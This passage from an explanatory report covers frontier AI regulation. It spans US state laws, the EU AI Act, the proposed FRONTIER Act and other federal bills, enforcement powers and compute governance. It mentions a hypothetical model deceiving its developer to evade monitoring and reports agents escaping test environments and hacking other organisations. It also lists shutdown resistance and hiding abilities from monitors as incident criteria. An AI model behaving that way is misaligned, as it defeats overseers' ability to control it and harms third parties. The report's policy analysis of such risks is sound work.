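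California and Illinois don't require a transparency report for a model that Larkfield never releases, or for one that it gives to a partner mainly for evaluation. If Larkfield keeps its most capable model for its own research, the public may not learn that the model exists.

### Incident reports

On a Monday in September, Larkfield's staff discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is a "critical safety incident". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Larkfield has 72 hours to report it, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it must notify the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by Thursday. New York also has a 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier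 AI Models*, 2026), while California allows 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require Larkfield to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Illinois requires the first report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but not a cause or a remedy. That's reasonable for a report made on the third day, but the law never requires a fuller one later.

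The definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the deadline. In California and Illinois, the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition applies to loss of control over a model, and New York's definition also includes it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkfield's best model, Larkfield would not have to report the theft to these states unless someone was hurt or killed. A model that broke into another company's computers on its own might also fall outside the definition, unless it had deceived its developer or caused catastrophic harm. Models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks this year, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst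 harms* (2026).

The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Stolen weights are therefore reportable even if no one is injured.

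### Protection for employees

If Larkfield decides that an event isn't a critical safety incident, the authorities may hear about it only from an employee. The California and Illinois laws forbid frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such reports either.

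Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. In Illinois, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

These rights belong only to covered employees, whom Illinois defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of Larkfield's safety team qualifies. A sales engineer who sees a customer building something alarming, or an accountant who notices that the safety team's budget has vanished, probably doesn't qualify and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The definition doesn't mention independent contractors.

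### Who checks the developer

So far Larkfield has written its own plan, run its own tests and summarised its own results. Illinois is the first of the three states to require someone else to check this work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the California and New York frameworks and parts of the EU AI Act, which rely mainly on developers' own documents.

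From 2028, Larkfield must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have people with expertise in frontier-model safety, and it gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what Larkfield has published. Its report must state whether Larkfield has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

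The Illinois General Assembly included some protections for auditor independence. Larkfield and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But Larkfield still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year. An auditor with one or two large clients has an incentive to please them even without a bonus for a favorable result. Larkfield may also restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. Even the state agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted report.

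An honest audit is also limited because it checks only compliance with the law, and the law lets Larkfield set its own thresholds. If Larkfield faithfully follows a weak framework, it will pass.

The supply of competent auditors is uncertain too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Illinois has no register or licence for auditors, so Larkfield must largely judge for itself whether an auditor is qualified.

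| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Under the code, unredacted copy to the AI Office | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | Under the code, detailed report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries |
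| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Under the code, independent evaluators in most cases | No audit, but the framework must describe the use of third parties | No audit | Annual independent audit |

### Evidence of compliance

New York and Illinois have no compliance record yet because developers' duties there have not begun. California's have applied since January 2026, but SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request the files and count them. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in 2027, and Illinois's in 2029.

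Published frameworks are easier to find, but they are weak evidence that the law has changed anything, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. The California Legislature noted this when it passed SB 53, but complained that not all of the developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A better test would be whether the frameworks have become more specific since the law took effect, and whether companies have followed them when doing so was expensive.

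OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025, while Meta declined. By signing, developers promised to comply, but the documents that would show whether they have done so go mainly to the AI Office.

The White House has also relied on promises. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing." The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for future regulation. It covers more of the country than the Illinois audit rule and could take effect sooner, but a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

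### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to put these duties into federal law began on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. Both the duties and the ban on state regulation would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

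*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its authors split it up and, on July 23, introduced the safety rules for the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold but sorts developers by both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

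| Developer | Size over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also a published framework, an annual audit, registration and regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

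If Larkfield has spent $6 billion on AI development in three years, it counts as large but not very large. Most of its duties would be similar to those in Illinois, but several would be stricter. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Larkfield could no longer decide alone what a sufficient plan contains. If it redacted a published document, it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. It would also have to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was injured.

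The bill is weaker in other ways. It has no whistleblower protections, although the June draft included some. Its ban on false statements covers only those a developer "knowingly" makes in its transparency report, whereas SB 53 bans any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The licensed verifiers are the most ambitious part. They would check whether a company follows its framework, as an ordinary audit does, and also judge whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. A verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft the regulator never sees. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will address any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that response is adequate. If new evidence undermined an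 earlier finding, the verifier would have to report again within seven days.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

p × H < B

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would do and B is the expected benefit. Suppose a verifier puts a model's expected benefit at $500 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. At a probability of 1%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 6% it is $600 billion and the model fails. It would be very hard to justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other on present evidence, and many people would object to a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster whatever the benefits. The test also compares benefits that go largely to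 the company and its customers with harms that could fall on anyone.

Verifiers would need a federal licence, and to get one they would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. They could lose it if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless they had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy, so they would have a reason to report problems. But they would still be hired by the companies they assess, and would have few other potential clients of that size. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but it would mean that a verifier that was merely careless risked losing only its licence.

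### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more trouble for the bill than any of these duties. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

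This is narrower than the June draft, which would also have displaced California's AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. But the July text also goes further, because it has no expiry date. If Congress passed the bill and then neglected it for ten years, the states could not fill the gap.

Supporters want developers to answer to one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulation and that oversight should not undermine American innovation. Larkfield's Monday in September is an example of such a patchwork, with one incident involving three state governments and two deadlines. The laws could drift further apart as New York's new office writes its own rules and legislatures amend their statutes.

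For now, though, the patchwork is small because the three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". If Larkfield reports every incident within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit, it has done most of what the other two states require. State AI bills on other subjects are much more numerous and a better example of a patchwork, but the July clause would not affect most of them.

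Opponents argue that federal law should set a minimum level of protection, and that pre-emption would instead set a maximum. The June draft would have barred states from regulating how models are built, which critics consider the most important stage for safety, Broadband Breakfast reports. Worker and consumer advocates add that states would lose tools they already use. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reports.

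The July bill would require more of developers in California than current law does, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a broader definition of an incident and compulsory audits. The strongest objection is that it would prevent states from later requiring catastrophic-risk reports from smaller developers, even though the California legislature has warned about them. The pre-emption clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, so smaller developers would have no duties under the federal bill either.

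In November, Trahan began reworking the bill. The new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This addresses the objection about a ceiling, but it gives up much of the uniformity that attracted the bill's Republican supporters. It could also lead to disputes over which law is stricter. For example, California's incident deadline is weaker than the one in the July bill, but its ban on false statements is broader. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties.

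Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of December 4, lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones, according to the Associated Press. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

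## What governments can do to enforce the rules: fines, suspension, licences and bans

A developer's duties have little effect unless someone can act against a company that ignores them. A government can impose fines, which are the mildest response, take a model off the market, require permission before a company trains or releases one, or ban a whole class of models. Four of the powers below exist only in federal bills, which lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

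| Power | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines under the EU AI Act | European Commission | In force for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Fines under state laws | State attorneys general, through the courts | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow from January 2027 |
| Restriction or recall of a model in the EU | European Commission | In force since August 2026; the Commission has so far requested information |
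| Export controls on access to a model | US Commerce Department | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Proposed |
| Shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Proposed |
| Federal testing as a condition of release | Department of Energy | Proposed |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress | Proposed |

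### Fines

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. As a formula:

F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

F is the largest possible fine and T is the company's turnover. The fixed sum equals 3% of turnover at €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below that. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe 0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion. Larkfield, the imaginary developer with turnover of $2 billion a year, could owe $60 million.

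The Commission sets the fine without going to court first. The company can then challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

In the American states, the attorney general must bring a civil case, so a judge sees the evidence before the company pays anything. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also uses civil penalties.

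A company with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so a fine of that size is unlikely to change its decisions on its own unless a state can count many separate violations. A public finding that the company misled people about safety might influence it more. Anderljung and colleagues note that financial regulators in the US and EU publish their penalties, and they consider such publicity a useful deterrent.

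*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would count each day of a breach as a separate violation, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million. A single breach lasting a year could cost $365 million, about a quarter of the EU maximum for the $50 billion company. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day.

### Restricting a model in the European Union

The Commission can also keep a model off the European market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

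In practice, the Commission's AI Office starts by sending a company a binding request for information with a deadline. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A decision to restrict a model would presumably be based on these answers and tests.

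The AI Office sent its first requests on August 29. Some concerned safety and went to developers of the most advanced models, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office later sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

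Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The proceedings would begin at least five months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers contest its reach, and the act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting round this by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission could recall a model that misbehaves when customers use it but would have much less power over one that does so in the laboratory.

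Cases may also take years. In October the Commission published draft procedural rules for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made its underlying model. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft doesn't cover the models themselves, but it suggests the Commission doesn't expect quick cases.

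The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission has now had its new powers for four months. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several organisations that urged it to use them early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

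### Emergency suspension

The US government has acted much faster by using export controls, which were meant for something else. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, even those working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time.

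The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Export controls are poorly suited to this job. They determine which foreigners may have a technology, so they don't help if the danger is that an American criminal will misuse a model or that its developer can't control it. In this case, a rule about foreigners also cut off every American user.

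The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure specifically for such emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
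2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To extend the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
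4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A company that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The procedure favours speed over protecting the developer. The Secretary may appoint the officer who conducts the hearing, and courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds. If the $50 billion company earned half its revenue from one model, a 45-day suspension of that model would cost it about $3 billion in sales, twice the maximum EU fine, before any judge had looked at the evidence.

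Much would depend on the word "imminent". The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this would give the Secretary a lot of room to act, because the risk must exist now but the disaster might be years away. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the government would have too little room, because it would learn about many smaller incidents but could still act only on large events.

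The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them for other reasons, such as ordinary concerns about foreign access to military technology.

A suspension order is useless if the company can't stop its model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to be able to stop an AI system from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

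The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be, for example, a model resisting being shut down, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage also counts.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days, so a judge might see the case weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having a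 kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

The Secretary could act only after an incident, and the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the bill wouldn't have applied. The government could reply that a test stops being structured once the agents escape from it, but the bill should settle this explicitly. A kill switch also can't stop people from running an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

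### Licences

A regulator has to find out that something is wrong before it can impose a fine or suspension. Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's approval before it can go ahead. Neither the EU nor the United States currently requires a licence for frontier models.

Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval: the developer would have to show that a model meets set safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply before training and could require a risk assessment and protection against theft. It would therefore cover theft and internal use, which can cause harm before any release.

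Development licences are less common but have precedents. American companies need a special certificate to test experimental aircraft, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

The paper doesn't recommend licensing the models of 2023, because the burdens might be out of proportion to the risks. It would hold off on licensing until there was evidence of possible large-scale harm that other rules couldn't deal with. This summer's hacks strengthen the case that such evidence now exists, although they did far less damage than the catastrophes the paper describes.

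The closest proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model, even as open source, unless they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the other laws cap their fines. These details come from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

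According to Biometric Update, the bill would require developers to take part in tests but would not set a standard that their models must meet. It is therefore closer to a compulsory inspection than a licence, since a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. However, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences, within 360 days. Its options would extend to nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

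Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says testing before release is important but not enough, and wants incident reports as well. A licence would have the same limitation, since a regulator can judge only what the tests reveal.

### Bans on superintelligence

A ban goes further than a licence because no amount of safety evidence would let a company go ahead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.

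WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

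If a system has to meet only one of these criteria, the ban could cover models that companies have today, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. If it must meet all of them, developers might not know that they had built a prohibited system until it refused to shut down. A ban on development would need warning signs that a regulator can measure during training, and nobody has agreed on any.

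The pause could also leave a developer that does everything right waiting years for Congress to create an agency. Supporters may well see this as an advantage, because it would give the industry a strong reason to want the agency. The pause would stop only developers within reach of American law, so it would work much better alongside international limits on training.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, reportedly plans a narrower one. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

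### Should developers need permission first?

The best argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. A fine deters a company only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual turnover could make $2 billion by breaking the rule and releasing a model three months early, and it sees a 50% chance of receiving the maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion. The expected fine is $750 million, so the company still expects to come out $1.25 billion ahead.

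Larger fines help up to a point, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than that. Payment also wouldn't bring back anyone who died. A company that risks $10 trillion in damage with only $1 trillion to lose will take more risk than the public would want, even if it is certain to get caught. A licence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone paying afterwards.

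Critics reply that regulators don't know enough to decide. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was no robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise would be easier to capture, meaning it would come to serve the companies it oversees. Staffing is a problem even for less ambitious schemes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the jobs the bill gives one new office, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders.

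One reply is that a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator could refuse permission until the company had made a convincing case, and wouldn't have to discover every danger itself. The Department of Energy also has supercomputers and national security expertise that a new agency would lack. These points only partly answer the objection, since officials still have to tell a good safety case from a bad one. But officials' ignorance is at least as much of a problem with emergency orders, when they may have only days to decide.

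Another objection is that licensing protects the companies that already lead the market. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.04% of annual revenue for the $50 billion company but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Established companies also have more staff to lobby the regulator and more jobs to offer its officials. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can increase the power of established companies. They suggest subsidising smaller developers, making officials wait before they can join companies they have regulated, and involving many interest groups in writing the rules.

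How serious this is depends on the threshold. A start-up that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations today can probably afford an application, but as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would also cover companies that can't afford one.

Delay also does harm, because doctors, programmers and the people who defend computer networks can't use a model while it is stuck in review, and developers in other countries can catch up. Deadlines for the regulator would limit this harm. Supporters also argue that society can recover from a late product but not from a catastrophe. This is usually right, but someone who dies waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to find can't recover either. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

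Both sides cite the AI companies' own support for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models and publish their safety plans before release. After the June shutdown, the company said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Supporters of regulation argue that a company would not want the government to have this power over its products unless it thought the danger was real. Sceptics suspect that leading companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. President Trump has also questioned the companies' call, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

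This evidence is weaker than either side claims. The major developers were already publishing safety plans, so they gave up little by supporting a law that requires them. In its June statement, Anthropic was also asking for limits on a government that had just used an export order to shut down its two newest models. The industry is also divided. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the federal legislation could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company's support for a licence that could delay its own next model would be much more informative than its support for disclosure.

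## Why computing power can be governed, and when it cannot

A government can't inspect or suspend a training run it doesn't know about. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best thing to monitor and control because large amounts of it are easy to detect, its owner can exclude other people from using it, it is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate its production. They rate data, algorithms and skilled people lower, though models need those too.

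| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and some have held up better than others since 2024.

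### Detectability

AI data centres are industrial sites that use a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW), excluding networking, storage and cooling. The largest sites now have about 40 times that capacity. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks them from outside. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

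Epoch AI gets these figures from satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes drones. When it doesn't know which chips a site holds, it can estimate the power capacity from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the time, its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW. A government with inspectors and electricity records could make more accurate estimates.

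Algorithms and data leave no such traces. A researcher can develop a better training method on a whiteboard, and datasets don't show up in satellite images.

However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial building, though probably at much greater cost. Smaller sites are also harder to find. The 100,000 chips that could pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days would draw about 128 MW if they were H100s. A tenth as many would need more than nine months but draw only 13 MW, far below the 100 MW or so at which Epoch AI usually starts tracking a site. Detection therefore works best against developers who want to train quickly, as most frontier developers do.

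### Excludability

Anyone who wants to use an AI chip has to own or rent it, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access. Two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. If hackers break into a cluster, its owner can remove them once they're discovered and get the computing power back.

Information is different, because a thief who copies a dataset keeps the copy. Deleting the paper that published an algorithm doesn't delete the copies either. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

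Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Governments and international inspectors track nuclear material from the mine through enrichment to disposal, using serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits. This has kept the risks more or less under control for decades, even though knowledge is much harder to contain than material. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Enriched uranium has only a few uses, while the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes malware, so a regulator can know where the chips are and still know little about what their owner intends.

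A government can also deny access to chips much more easily before a sale than after it. It can refuse to license a new shipment, but it would struggle to recover chips already in another country.

### Quantifiability

Anyone with access to a data centre can count its chips, and manufacturers publish the chips' speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody can measure skilled people this way. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. A government register of machine-learning experts would also threaten their privacy and freedom of association.

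Comparing different chips takes more work. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But Horinger has about 170 MW of power capacity, 18% of Colossus 2's, so judging by power alone would overstate its relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. *AI data centers updates* reports that in early November Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's main chip type from 118,000 chips to 104,700.

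Sastry and colleagues claim that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify, but they overstate how easy it is to verify. Counting chips shows how much computation they could do, while a training threshold depends on how much they did for one model. Ansari found that regulators still rely on developers' own figures for the amount used. The count does set a useful upper limit. A hundred thousand H100s can't perform much more than 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a day at their standard training precision, so a regulator can rule out a frontier training run by a company that has only a few hundred.

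### A concentrated supply chain

An advanced AI chip depends on a designer, a factory (called a foundry if it makes chips for other companies), and the factory's machines. One company leads in each of these three areas.

Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. Those figures are old. They also exclude custom AI chips such as Google's TPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips must be lower.

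Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chip fabrication market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's position in AI chips. In 2020, TSMC made about 90% of the contract chips in the most advanced categories.

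TSMC in turn relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and developing the technology took decades and billions of dollars. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

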